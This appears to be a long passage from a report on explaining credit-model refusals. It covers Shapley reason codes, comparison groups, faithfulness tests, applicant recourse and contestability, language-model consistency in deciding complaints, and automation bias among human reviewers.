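In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Agus Sudjianto had also worked on the Wells Fargo proposal. They simulated credit bureau records, trained a gradient-boosted model on them and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. Because they had written the simulation, they knew each applicant's true risk, which a real lender never knows.

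In each of five runs, 400 refused applicants were each compared with 50 people who had only just passed. The 50 were either chosen at random or picked because the model treated them most like the refused applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar group gave 32% of the refused applicants a different leading reason for their refusal.

Other changes mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true risk formula and kept the random group, the leading reason changed for about 7%. When they trained the model with a different gradient-boosting program, the leading reason changed for 3% to 6%. A lender that tests its model thoroughly but accepts its software's default comparison group may therefore have overlooked the bigger influence on its notices.

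They chose one applicant to describe in detail because the change was especially large. This person had recently fallen more than 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 card limit. The table shows the results converted to the scale used for the £5,000 loan, where an extra 40 points doubles the odds of repayment.

| | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of card limit used | 53% | 27% |
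| People with a payment 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Points lost for late payments | 108 | 35 |
| Points lost for card debt | −4 | 66 |
| Points lost for age of credit file | 23 | 0 |
| Total gap, including other inputs | 102 | 101 |

The random group used as much of their card limits as the applicant did, so card debt explained little of the gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, so card debt explained most of the gap there. Both sets of figures add up to the total gap, which is a useful check on the arithmetic but doesn't show which group the lender should have used.

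The applicant's true risk gives some guidance. Sudjianto and Burakov calculated how much each part of the record raised the odds of default, given the rest. Late payments multiplied the odds by about 7.5 and card debt by about 2.9. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that these figures measure risk and do not explain a score gap, so a lender should not print them as reasons. But the figures do show that late payments and card debt both raised the applicant's risk, and using the random group would have left card debt off the notice.

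Using the random group also made the age of the credit file the second-largest reason, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulated risk formula contained a deliberate quirk that made young files less risky among people with high card use, and the model had learned it. The reason would therefore be true, and an American lender would have to print it. The lender should also examine the model when such a reason appears. If the lender had constrained the model so that an older file could never lower a score, comparing the applicant with people whose files were all younger could not have produced this reason.

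### Grouping related inputs

Credit models often contain several measures of the same thing. Suppose the lender in the first example replaces card use with two nearly identical inputs, use last month and use last quarter, and the model relies on them equally. Each now gets 13 points, while the missed payment still gets 21. The missed payment therefore becomes the leading reason, even though the applicant's finances and score have not changed.

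Treating related inputs as one group avoids this. The lender switches them all at once and gives the group a single share. Nair and colleagues tried it on an invented card applicant with an 86% predicted chance of default. Their model had ten inputs, and these were the largest shares of the gap:

| Separate inputs | Share | Grouped inputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 or more days late, last 12 months | 31.3% | Late payments | 75.7% |
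| Total amount overdue | 28.9% | Age of credit file | 30.2% |
| Age of credit file | 26.5% | | |
| Late accounts, last 6 months | 16.6% | | |

The applicant learns the same thing from three of the four separate reasons. The grouped version has two reasons and makes it much clearer that late payments mattered most. The grouped shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favour.

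A lender cannot get a group's share by adding up the separate shares of its inputs. The separate shares of the three late-payment inputs add up to 76.8%, but their share as a group is 75.7%. The share for the age of the credit file also rose, even though that input was not grouped. The averages change because grouping leaves out the combinations in which only some of a group's inputs have been switched. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the same is true of the standard software for explaining tree models, so a lender has to calculate group shares directly.

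Some of those partial combinations are also impossible. Card use is the balance divided by the limit. If the software switches the balance but not the limit or the percentage, it creates a person with a £9,000 balance on a £10,000 limit who is using 20% of it. Nobody like that exists in the training data, so the model's score for them means very little. Switching the three together keeps them consistent. Combinations across groups can still be implausible, and Sudjianto and Burakov did not check whether theirs were.

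Groups can also be too broad. If the lender in the first example put all three problems under "credit history", the group would account for all 57 points and the notice would list only one reason. The arithmetic would be correct, but the applicant would not know whether to look at their balances, their payments or the age of their accounts.

### Turning a share into a sentence

The lender next has to match each input or group to a phrase on the notice. Many lenders use a fixed table of reason codes, often based on the sample form in Regulation B. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study by FinRegLab and Stanford University researchers, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) describe this step as frequently automated but dependent on each lender's judgment. They ask how much is lost when a lender reduces a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand inputs to four codes.

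A lender can calculate a group's share correctly and still word the reason poorly. In the simulated case with 66 points lost for card debt, the card-debt group contained the balance, the limit and the percentage used. "Balances too high", "credit limits too low" and "too much of your limit in use" would all fit the number. The applicant's limit was close to the similar group's average and their balance was about twice that group's average, which points to the first or third phrase. The lender has to look at the underlying values to see this.

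The share also does not show which way an input should move. In an example from Albini and colleagues, two refused applicants have similar shares, but one would need a lower value of the main input and the other a higher one. Regulation B does not require a lender to state the direction, but the lender can work it out by comparing the applicant's value with the comparison group's average.

Joint effects are harder to put into words. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a $200,000 balance than on a $50,000 one. If the notice listed both the late payments and the balance, the applicant might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans. "Late mortgage payments" is probably the better reason to print here, with the balance recorded in the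 lender's file.

For the applicant with 583 points, the lender could write:

- balances too high compared with your card limits;
- a missed payment on your credit file;
- short credit history.

The applicant can check each of these against their own records. The lender can add the figures 26, 21 and 10, though American law does not require them.

A table of reason codes also goes out of date. If the lender retrains its model but keeps the old table, the table may have no phrases for new inputs, and the software may assign them the closest existing ones.

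### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model did. A lender can test it by changing the applicant's data, running the model again and checking whether the score responds as the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight such tests.

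Infidelity tests the numbers in an explanation. The tester changes some inputs, adds up the shares the explanation gives them, and compares the total with the actual change in the score:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)².

Lower infidelity is better. In one example, an explanation attributes 26 points to high card use, 21 to a missed payment and 10 to a short history, and the tester removes one problem at a time. Removing the high card use raises the score by 32 points and removing the missed payment raises it by 27, so both predictions are 6 points too low. Removing the short history raises it by 10, as predicted. Infidelity is the mean squared error, (36 + 36 + 0) ÷ 3, or 24.

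A rival explanation with shares of 32, 27 and 10 has an infidelity of zero on this test. But its shares add up to 69, and the applicant lost only 57 points. If the tester also removes high card use and the missed payment together, the score rises by 47. The Shapley shares for these two factors add up to exactly 47, while the rival's add up to 59. Averaged over all four changes, infidelity is 18 for the Shapley shares and 36 for the rival, so the Shapley shares now do better.

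The other two tests apply to a list of reasons without numbers. Sufficiency measures how much of the case for refusal disappears when only the listed problems remain, and a lower result is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when the listed problems are removed, and a higher result is better:

sufficiency = points lost with all problems − points lost with only the listed problems

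comprehensiveness = points lost with all problems − points lost without the listed problems.

Computer scientists first used these two tests on models that read text, where they could simply delete words. A lender cannot delete someone's card use, so it has to substitute a reference applicant's value, and the results again depend on which reference it picks. With the 640-point reference, these are the results for every possible notice with two reasons:

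| Reasons on the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Card use and missed payment | 10 | 47 |
| Card use and short history | 27 | 42 |
| Missed payment and short history | 32 | 37 |

Both tests prefer the notice that the Shapley values would produce.

### When the tests contradict each other

The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests can disagree. Suppose a lender deducts 50 points if an applicant's file shows a bankruptcy, a court judgment or both. An applicant has both, but the notice lists only the bankruptcy. With the bankruptcy alone, the applicant would still lose all 50 points, so sufficiency is zero, the best possible result. Removing the bankruptcy would not change the deduction either, because the judgment remains, so comprehensiveness is also zero, which is the worst possible result.

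Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which each of three explanations of the same decision does best on a different test. The model has four inputs. The score for refusal is 20 when all four are at the applicant's values and 0 when none are. Each explanation assigns every input a share and lists the two inputs with the largest shares.

| | Shares of inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs listed | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
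|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Explanation B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Explanation C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

B does better than C on sufficiency, because the inputs B lists (2 and 3) score 7 on their own, while those C lists (3 and 4) score 6. C does better on comprehensiveness, because removing its inputs leaves a score of only 1, while removing B's leaves 5. A does best on infidelity, because its shares exactly match the change in score when each input is removed on its own, but the two inputs it lists score just 1 by themselves.

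In this model, an additional adverse input never weakens the case for refusal, so monotonic constraints would not have prevented the contradiction. The contradiction arises because some inputs matter much more when combined with certain others.

A vendor could run several tests on its explanation tool and report only the one it passed. A lender buying such a tool should therefore decide which test fits its refusal notices before seeing any results.

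### What would make a notice faithful

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test is correct for every purpose. A list of reasons can mean that the reasons together were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them, and each meaning needs its own test. To choose a test, a lender has to consider the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application.

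They conclude that the comparison should be with applicants who would have been approved, preferably close to the cutoff. Applicants need a refusal notice to tell them where they fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' own illustration used a much stronger reference, with a predicted default chance of 1.6% when the bank would have accepted up to 25%. The conclusion is reasonable, but the case of the applicant with 583 points shows that closeness to the cutoff isn't enough. The approved applicants with 610 and 615 points were both near it, yet each comparison hid a problem that the notice should have mentioned.

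They leave open how a lender should treat joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between the short history and the card use, giving each 2. A notice with two reasons would therefore list late payments and enquiries and omit the combination that raised the log-odds most.

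But correcting the card use alone would remove all 4, more than correcting either listed problem would. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

The lender could instead rank each problem by the effect of removing it alone. That would fix this example but fail for the applicant with both a bankruptcy and a court judgment, since removing only one of them changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement rule.

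A lender can still reduce the damage by using both methods. It can select reasons by their Shapley shares, then check whether removing any one of the unlisted problems would have led to approval. If so, that problem belongs on the notice, even if its share was small. A notice with four reasons would already include every problem in the four-problem example, so the check matters more when a model has dozens of inputs.

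### How well explanation tools perform

Many lenders buy their explanation software, so they also depend on a vendor's choices. Blattner and colleagues tested tools from seven companies (Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several free ones, including LIME and SHAP, which is the most popular software for calculating Shapley values. In 2023 they wrote that they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending.

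Every tool received the same credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression with about forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. The models were trained on American credit bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. For each refused applicant, a tool had to identify the inputs that drove the refusal.

Nobody knew the true answer for the complex models, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They checked whether other people with similar values of the chosen inputs were also likely to be refused, which resembles a test of sufficiency. They also improved the chosen inputs and measured how far the predicted risk fell, which resembles a test of comprehensiveness. For comparison, they did the same with inputs picked at random and with inputs closely correlated with the chosen ones.

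Some tools clearly did better than both the correlated inputs and the random ones, for simple and complex models alike. Others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. According to FinRegLab, improving the inputs that the weak tools identified sometimes moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. A notice based on such a tool could list reasons that had little to do with the refusal. The gap between good and bad tools was widest for the most complex models, where a lender is least able to spot a wrong explanation by reading the model.

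Many tools based on SHAP did well, but some did not, and FinRegLab suggests that differences in software and in how the tools sampled the data could be responsible. A lender therefore learns little about how well a product works from a vendor's statement that it "uses Shapley values".

The most faithful tools also gave the same reasons more often. Their reasons still differed for complex models, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, and both would become "late payments" on a notice. Grouping therefore makes notices more consistent as well as easier to read. But agreement between tools is weak evidence on its own, because two tools that use the same poor comparison group can give the same poor reasons.

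The study has important limits for anyone buying a tool. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some inputs, so they could not test how well the tools' answers translated into the sentences on a notice. Their models had also gone through less testing and revision than the models lenders use. They published the results without saying which company had produced them.

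*Model Explainability* (2025), a promotional paper from Zest AI, one of the seven vendors, says the accuracy of the company's key factors "has been empirically validated". The results are anonymous, so they can neither confirm nor refute this. A lender can run the same kinds of test on its own model and refused applicants, and should ask any vendor to allow such tests.

### A checklist for an auditor

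An auditor needs access to the model, the code that selects the reasons and the data as they stood on the day of each decision. A random sample of a few hundred refusals is a sensible start, with extra cases from small groups of applicants and from any product with unusual inputs.

1. Recalculate the score. Run the stored data through the version of the model in use that day. If the result differs from the recorded score, find out why before looking at the reasons.
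2. Identify what led to the refusal. If a separate rule rejected the applicant, the score cannot supply the reason.
3. Ask for the written policy on comparison groups. It should state who is in the group, how far above the cutoff they scored, and why the lender chose them. "The software's default" is not a policy.
4. Check that the shares add up to the score gap. If they don't, there is a calculation error or an approximation that someone needs to measure.
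5. Repeat the calculation with another defensible comparison group and count how often the leading reason changes. Sudjianto and Burakov's 32% offers a rough point of comparison. Read the affected cases to see whether the original notices left out serious problems.
6. Look at how the lender groups inputs. Confirm that it calculates each group's share directly, and that inputs linked by arithmetic, such as balance, limit and percentage used, always change together.
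7. Replace the listed problems with the comparison group's values and record how far the score rises. Do the same with an equal number of other inputs, chosen at random, and with inputs correlated to the listed ones. The listed problems should win by a clear margin in most cases.
8. Remove each unlisted problem on its own. Flag every case in which the applicant would then have been approved.
9. Give the printed reasons to a colleague who has not seen the shares, and ask which entries in the applicant's file they would check. If the colleague looks in the wrong place, the wording is at fault even when the numbers are right.
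10. Collect the reasons that seem absurd, such as "length of credit history" for someone with a 24-year-old account. Send them to the people responsible for the model, and make sure nobody has been deleting them from notices.
11. Plant a known error. Add a false missed payment to a copy of an approved applicant's file, large enough to cause a refusal, and check that the notice lists it.
12. Repeat the audit when the lender changes the model, the cutoff, the comparison group, the explanation software or the table of reason codes.

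## Showing an applicant how to obtain or demand a different decision

The applicant who scored 583, below the 600 needed for approval, now has a notice that accurately gives the lender's reasons for refusing them. It lists high card balances, a missed payment and a short credit history. If those details are correct, the applicant needs to know what to change before applying again. If they are wrong, the applicant needs a way to get the refusal reversed.

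Huang and Grote (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that information suited to reapplying is often unsuited to challenging a refusal, and vice versa. Advice on reapplying is based on the assumptions that the refusal was correct and that the lender will cooperate, whereas an applicant who challenges a refusal suspects a mistake, which the lender may prefer them not to find.

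For example, if the applicant really missed the payment, they cannot undo it, so knowing about it does not help them get approved next month. But if the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, it is the most useful item on the notice, because without it the applicant would have scored 610 and the lender would have approved the loan.

### Finding the cheapest change that works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations, such as "we would have approved you if your income had been £3,000 higher". Their method searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. The lender only has to run its model on altered data, so it can produce such an explanation without disclosing the model's formula.

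The closest approved version may be someone the applicant cannot become, such as a person three years younger. In 2019 Ustun, Spangher and Liu set out a method for finding recourse, which is a change that a refused applicant can actually make and that would lead to approval. The lender has to solve this problem:

minimise cost(change)

subject to score(applicant after the change) ≥ cutoff, and the change being feasible.

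The cost can be in money, months or effort. The feasibility rules exclude growing younger or erasing the past. For the applicant with 583 points, the possibilities are:

| If this were different | Score | Result | Can the applicant bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use no longer high | 615 | Approved | Yes, by paying down the balance |
| Longer credit history | 593 | Refused | Only by waiting |
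| No missed payment | 610 | Approved | No, unless the entry is wrong |

All three reasons on the notice are true, but the applicant can act on only one of them, and the notice leaves out how much they would have to do. If the model treats card use above 50% of the limit as high, for example, an applicant who owes £2,700 on a £4,000 limit needs to pay off £700.

A counterfactual explanation usually changes one input and holds the others fixed, but a real action usually changes several. If the model also deducts 18 points for a newly opened account, an applicant who pays off the cards with a new loan gains 32 points, loses 18, ends up with 597 and is still refused. The lender therefore has to calculate the effect of the whole action. Huang and Grote describe methods that do this with a causal model, which specifies how changing one fact affects others.

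The applicant could also ask the card company to raise the limit to £5,400. The £2,700 balance would then be 50% of the limit, and the score would be 615. This costs nothing, but the applicant owes as much as before and may be no more likely to repay. Freiesleben, Meding and König hold in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that successful recourse changes both the decision and the facts behind it, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. By that standard, paying off £700 is better advice, even though it costs more.

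### When several rules each lead to a refusal

In a points system, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. But lenders also use rules that apply whatever the score. Suppose this lender refuses anyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, and the applicant moved in March. Paying off £700 would raise the score to 615, and the lender would still refuse.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studied this problem in explanations written by language models. In one case, a family applying for US public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone made them ineligible. The model correctly told them that their assets were too high and cited the right regulation, but did not mention the home. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be refused a second time.

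The study covered seven sets of rules, four for computer permissions and three for American benefits. In six of them, when there were several independent reasons for refusal, fixing any single one almost never led to approval. Fixing one reason is enough only if all the reasons share a fact, so that changing that fact removes them all.

Arunkumar then scored 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. When a refusal had several reasons, an explanation's correctness predicted whether it would help the applicant about as well as chance. Even among explanations that stated one reason completely, 37% gave the applicant no way to get approved. The most advanced models did much better, giving workable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, but most of the strongest models and settings fell below 80% when there were four or more independent reasons.

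None of the rules concerned credit, and a lender's score is less strict than a list of disqualifications. Still, a lender can easily apply the main lesson. Before sending advice, it should make the suggested change to the applicant's data and rerun the entire decision, including the fixed rules.

### Applicants with nothing they can change

Some applicants can't feasibly change anything that would get them a different decision. In Arunkumar's three benefit systems, this was true of between 45% and 86% of the refusals with several reasons, once the search excluded facts that an applicant couldn't reasonably be told to change. These percentages count every possible combination of facts once, so they don't measure how many real applicants are in this position.

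The same can happen with a credit score. Suppose a lender's cutoff is 620, and an applicant with a missed payment, a short history and low card use scores 615. They can only wait until their history is long enough to raise their score to 625. Listing "missed payment" and "short credit history" on the notice would be accurate, but would wrongly suggest to some people that they could have done something to raise their score sooner.

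The method by Ustun and colleagues can prove that no feasible change would reverse a scorecard's refusal. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to other models. Its method lists every set of input values that a person could reach through their own actions and runs the model on each one. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse. The check needs only the model's outputs, so a lender can also use it on a model bought from a vendor.

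A lender should run this check before it uses a model. If many refused applicants have no recourse, the model may rely too heavily on facts that people cannot change, and the lender can look for another model with similar accuracy. The lender should tell an applicant who has no recourse that nothing they do now will change the result, and give the earliest date on which reapplying might succeed.

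### Advice that expires

Suppose the applicant follows the lender's advice, pays off the £700 over six months and now scores 615. If the lender has meanwhile raised its cutoff from 600 to 620, it refuses them again. Each refused application may also have added an enquiry to their credit file.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) proposes a method for finding a change that would still work if the model shifted within a chosen range. In this example, the safer advice is to pay down the cards and wait for a longer history, which gives a score of 625. But if the cutoff never moved, the applicant would wait longer than necessary.

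Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. If thousands of refused applicants raise their card limits, using a small share of the limit stops being a sign of careful borrowing, and a model trained on the new data will give fewer points for it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König et al., 2025) analyses this effect and recommends advising people to change only things that cause the outcome. In lending, those are changes that make repayment more likely.

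A simpler solution is for the lender to honour its own advice. It could record the suggested change and promise to approve the applicant if they make it within six months and nothing else in their file gets worse. The applicant could then plan around a fixed target, though the lender would make a few loans that it would refuse under its newer model. Neither Regulation B nor the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires such a promise.

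### What a challenge needs

Now suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else. To get the refusal reversed, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used, have a way to correct the wrong entry, and reach somebody with the power to change the result. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, divides the ways a challenge can fail into five types, which would look like this for the applicant:

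| Type of failure | What happens to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The lender gives no reason, so they never learn of the missed payment |
| Explanation without evidence | The notice says "missed payment", but they cannot see which account or date it refers to |
| Evidence without a forum | They can prove the entry is wrong, but nobody at the lender accepts appeals |
| Forum without standards | A reviewer reads the proof but has no rule on what would justify a reversal |
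| Standards without remedies | The lender admits the error and leaves the refusal in place |

If the lender tells this applicant only the cheapest way to get approved, which is to pay off £700, they may do so and never learn about the false entry. They would then have paid £700 early to make up for someone else's missed payment, and the entry could still count against them with other lenders.

Huang and Grote make the same point with a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio the bank has recorded wrongly. If the bank said "we would have approved you with a ratio below 40%", the applicant could work out that their ratio was already lower and discover the error. But errors occur in unpredictable places, and the bank may not choose the statement that reveals this one. Showing people their recorded data and asking them to confirm it is more reliable. A lender can do this before it decides,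 when errors are easy to correct.

The applicant also needs to know how much proof is enough. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. A bank statement showing that the applicant paid on time should trigger a review. If the creditor then confirms the mistake and the corrected data produce a score of 610, the lender has no grounds to refuse, because its model and cutoff would have approved the loan.

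### Why an accurate explanation may not be enough

Several recent papers argue that firms and researchers rely too much on explanations to make decisions open to challenge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with identifying the underlying problem in 2017. An explanation can correctly show how much each input contributed to a decision and still be of no use to a person who wants to contest, correct or object to that decision.

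In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that developers designed explanation methods to improve their models, and that giving consumers the output to explain a credit score creates a "regulatory fiction" in which the lender complies on paper without helping anyone. Consumers need a justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the relevant rules and the reasoning that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness has to do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score.

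For this applicant, the lender might justify its decision by explaining that it counts recent missed payments because borrowers who have them default more often. It would also name the company that reported the payment, give the date, and say that it will reconsider if the applicant shows that the report is wrong. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) also argues that firms should justify decisions as well as describe them, partly because this helps people decide whether to accept or challenge the result.

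Górski's evidence that laypeople cannot use technical explanations comes largely from studies in which lawyers struggled with the output of explanation software. Refused borrowers may find a short list of points easier to use. Anyone could have used the table that showed a 32-point deduction for a debt the applicant had already settled. A justification can be a persuasive account of sensible lending rules that has little to do with why the model refused the applicant, so it needs the same faithfulness tests as a list of reasons.

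Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation can reveal inconsistent decisions without showing that a refused applicant should have got the loan. Suppose the explanation shows that the lender refused an applicant who used 51% of their card limit, but would have approved an otherwise identical applicant who used 50%. If the two deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions is wrong, but the mistake could be the approval.

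They find a similar gap in LIME, the straight-line approximation that the Wells Fargo researchers rejected for refusal notices. LIME might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which seems absurd. At best, this shows that the model's estimates are wrong for some people like the applicant, but the applicant's own estimate could still be on the correct side of the cutoff. They doubt that counterfactual Shapley values would do better, because these depend on the model's outputs for data far from the applicant's own.

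### Evidence that can support a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence relevant to the applicant's own case. The simplest is evidence that the data was wrong, as with the false missed payment. A lender that trusts its model has to accept the model's result for the corrected data.

Another is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains its model 100 times on the same records and varies only choices with no clear best answer, such as the random starting point. All 100 models are about equally accurate overall, but 70 refuse this applicant and 30 approve. Whichever answer the applicant's data really warrant, at least 30 models have it wrong. If the lender had no particular reason for using the model it chose, then

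chance that it misjudged the applicant ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing) = 30%.

The smaller share can never exceed 50%, so this figure alone cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. Models also tend to disagree about applicants near any cutoff, and a lender cannot approve all of them. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weak reason to reverse the decision without that review.

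The remaining kind is evidence that the model never used. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, but only because their bank failed to process a direct debit, and they have the bank's letter of apology. The data are correct, but the model has no input for why a payment was late. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who uses additional information makes no more mistakes on average than one who ignores it. A real lender has no formula for how the letter changes the odds of repayment, so someone has to read it and judge.

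They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this evidence, because it lets them express their point of view and directs firms to minimise errors. That reading goes well beyond what the EU's Court of Justice has decided about credit scores. Providing the evidence would also be expensive, since a lender would have to maintain many models to report how much their results differ.

The best argument for explanations is that an applicant cannot start a challenge without one. *The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, treats the right to an explanation as a likely prerequisite for the right to contest. The example of the false entry supports this, because a credit file can contain dozens of entries and the words "missed payment" tell the applicant which one to check. Without that explanation the applicant might not have looked,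 although it does not show whether the entry is accurate.

### Letting applicants test the model

Stewart proposes giving refused applicants a right to evidence as well as reasons. They would have 30 days to request access to a test copy of the exact model used to refuse them. They could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the scores. This would shift control of counterfactual explanations from the lender to applicants, who would choose what to change, so the lender could not select a harmless answer.

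The applicant with the false entry could prove in one try that the entry decided the case, by removing the missed payment and getting 610. That wouldn't prove the entry false, but a reviewer who receives the result along with the bank statement knows that the statement matters.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes about automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit. Among the disputes that had ended, people with some access to evidence won 101 out of 109, and people without any won 1 out of 11. The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. People with some access to evidence won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, and all four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

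These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove, so the sample leaves out many failures. Stewart also coded every case alone. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so people with a well-formed case were more likely to count as having evidence. Stewart acknowledges the selection problem and does not claim that access caused the wins.

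Testing also works better for some complaints than for others. The fact that a higher income would have led to approval is not evidence of a mistake, so Stewart looks mainly for changes that should not affect the decision but do, such as a different name on a job application. Credit models seldom use names, and if a model has no field for sex or ethnicity, there is no entry to change, so the Apple Card customers could not have tested their suspicion this way.

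Huang and Grote also want applicants to choose their own questions, but they warn that outsiders who ask enough questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the lender has to limit the number. Applicants may then waste the few they get, because they don't know which facts could help their case. Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law and the model and can help people decide what to ask. Nobody has yet shown what this would cost for ordinary loans or how many decisions it would change.

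Stewart expects modest demand, based on about 8 million credit file disputes a year among 200 million American consumers. Demand could be higher if credit repair firms automate their requests, as some already do with complaints. A lender can start smaller by showing applicants their data, letting them mark errors, and reporting the score that the corrected data would produce. This handles the false missed payment without giving anyone open access to the model.

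### When software decides the complaint

An applicant who can't get the lender to change its decision may file a formal complaint, but language models are starting to sort and resolve those too. The outcome could then depend on how well the applicant writes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this using complaints consumers sent to the CFPB.

Two language models were instructed to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. Three systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy such as a correction, and money. Two of them, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are older, smaller OpenAI models. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each remedy. The main test used 1,000 complaints and 72,000 rewrites.

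The systems were slightly more generous to complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people. In the main test, no group's chance of receiving money differed from its counterpart's by more than half a percentage point. The differences between versions of the same complaint were larger:

| System | Two versions get different answers on money | Complaints whose 36 versions do not all agree on money |
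|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

If GPT-5-mini decided 10,000 such complaints, and every customer had written in another of these styles, about 630 would have received a different decision on whether they got money. Some would have gained and others lost, so the average for each group hardly changes. A firm that compared only group averages would miss most of these differences.

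Some rewrites altered the facts, but this explains little of the inconsistency. In a sample, one language model flagged a significant change in 3.3% of rewrites and another in 11.7%. After Priest removed the flagged rewrites, and any in which the dollar amounts differed, GPT-4o-mini still gave different answers to 4.7% of pairs, compared with 5.0% before.

Priest also edited 200 complaints to add a documented bank error and a financial loss, or to make the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini awarded money about 91 percentage points more often for the versions with the error and loss. A customer therefore gains much more from stating the error, the amount and the proof than from polishing the prose.

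Rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision removed most of GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and social position. It also reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make either system noticeably more consistent. Taking a majority vote over three styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreements only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study did not test any bank's live system, and newer models may be more consistent. The prompt also told the models how often companies had granted each remedy in the past, which may have influenced the answers. But a firm can repeat the central test on its own system by rewording a sample of complaints and counting how often the remedy changes. If rewording a complaint changes the remedy, the firm should have a person decide it, because the software's answer depends on something other than the facts.

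## Making human review more than a formality

Human review of a disputed decision helps the applicant only if the reviewer notices errors and can correct them. The reviewer of the 463-point application had proof that the debt was settled but still confirmed the refusal. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee credit systems should stay aware of automation bias, but awareness is hard to inspect. A lender can more easily count how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

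### Why reviewers agree with the system

Checking a file properly takes effort and usually changes nothing. Suppose a thorough check takes 20 minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong. A reviewer who never misses an error will find one every 3 hours and 20 minutes on average. If the lender buys a better model that is wrong only once in fifty, the same reviewer will find one about every 17 hours. Dell'Acqua models this problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and predicts that people will pay less attention as an AI system improves. Their final decisions can then be worse than if they had worked with a weaker system that kept them alert.

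Many reviewers also lack time. People may accept a system's output without checking it when a task demands more time or mental capacity than they have, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025). Interfaces that make agreeing effortless, like the one-click screen in the loan example, have a similar effect, as do employers who treat the system as the authority.

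Blame also pushes reviewers towards confirming refusals. Without the settled debt, the applicant's chance of default was 9%. If a reviewer correctly overrules 100 refusals like this one, about nine of the loans will still go bad and the reviewer can be blamed for approving them, whereas wrongly confirming all 100 refusals leads to no bad loans.

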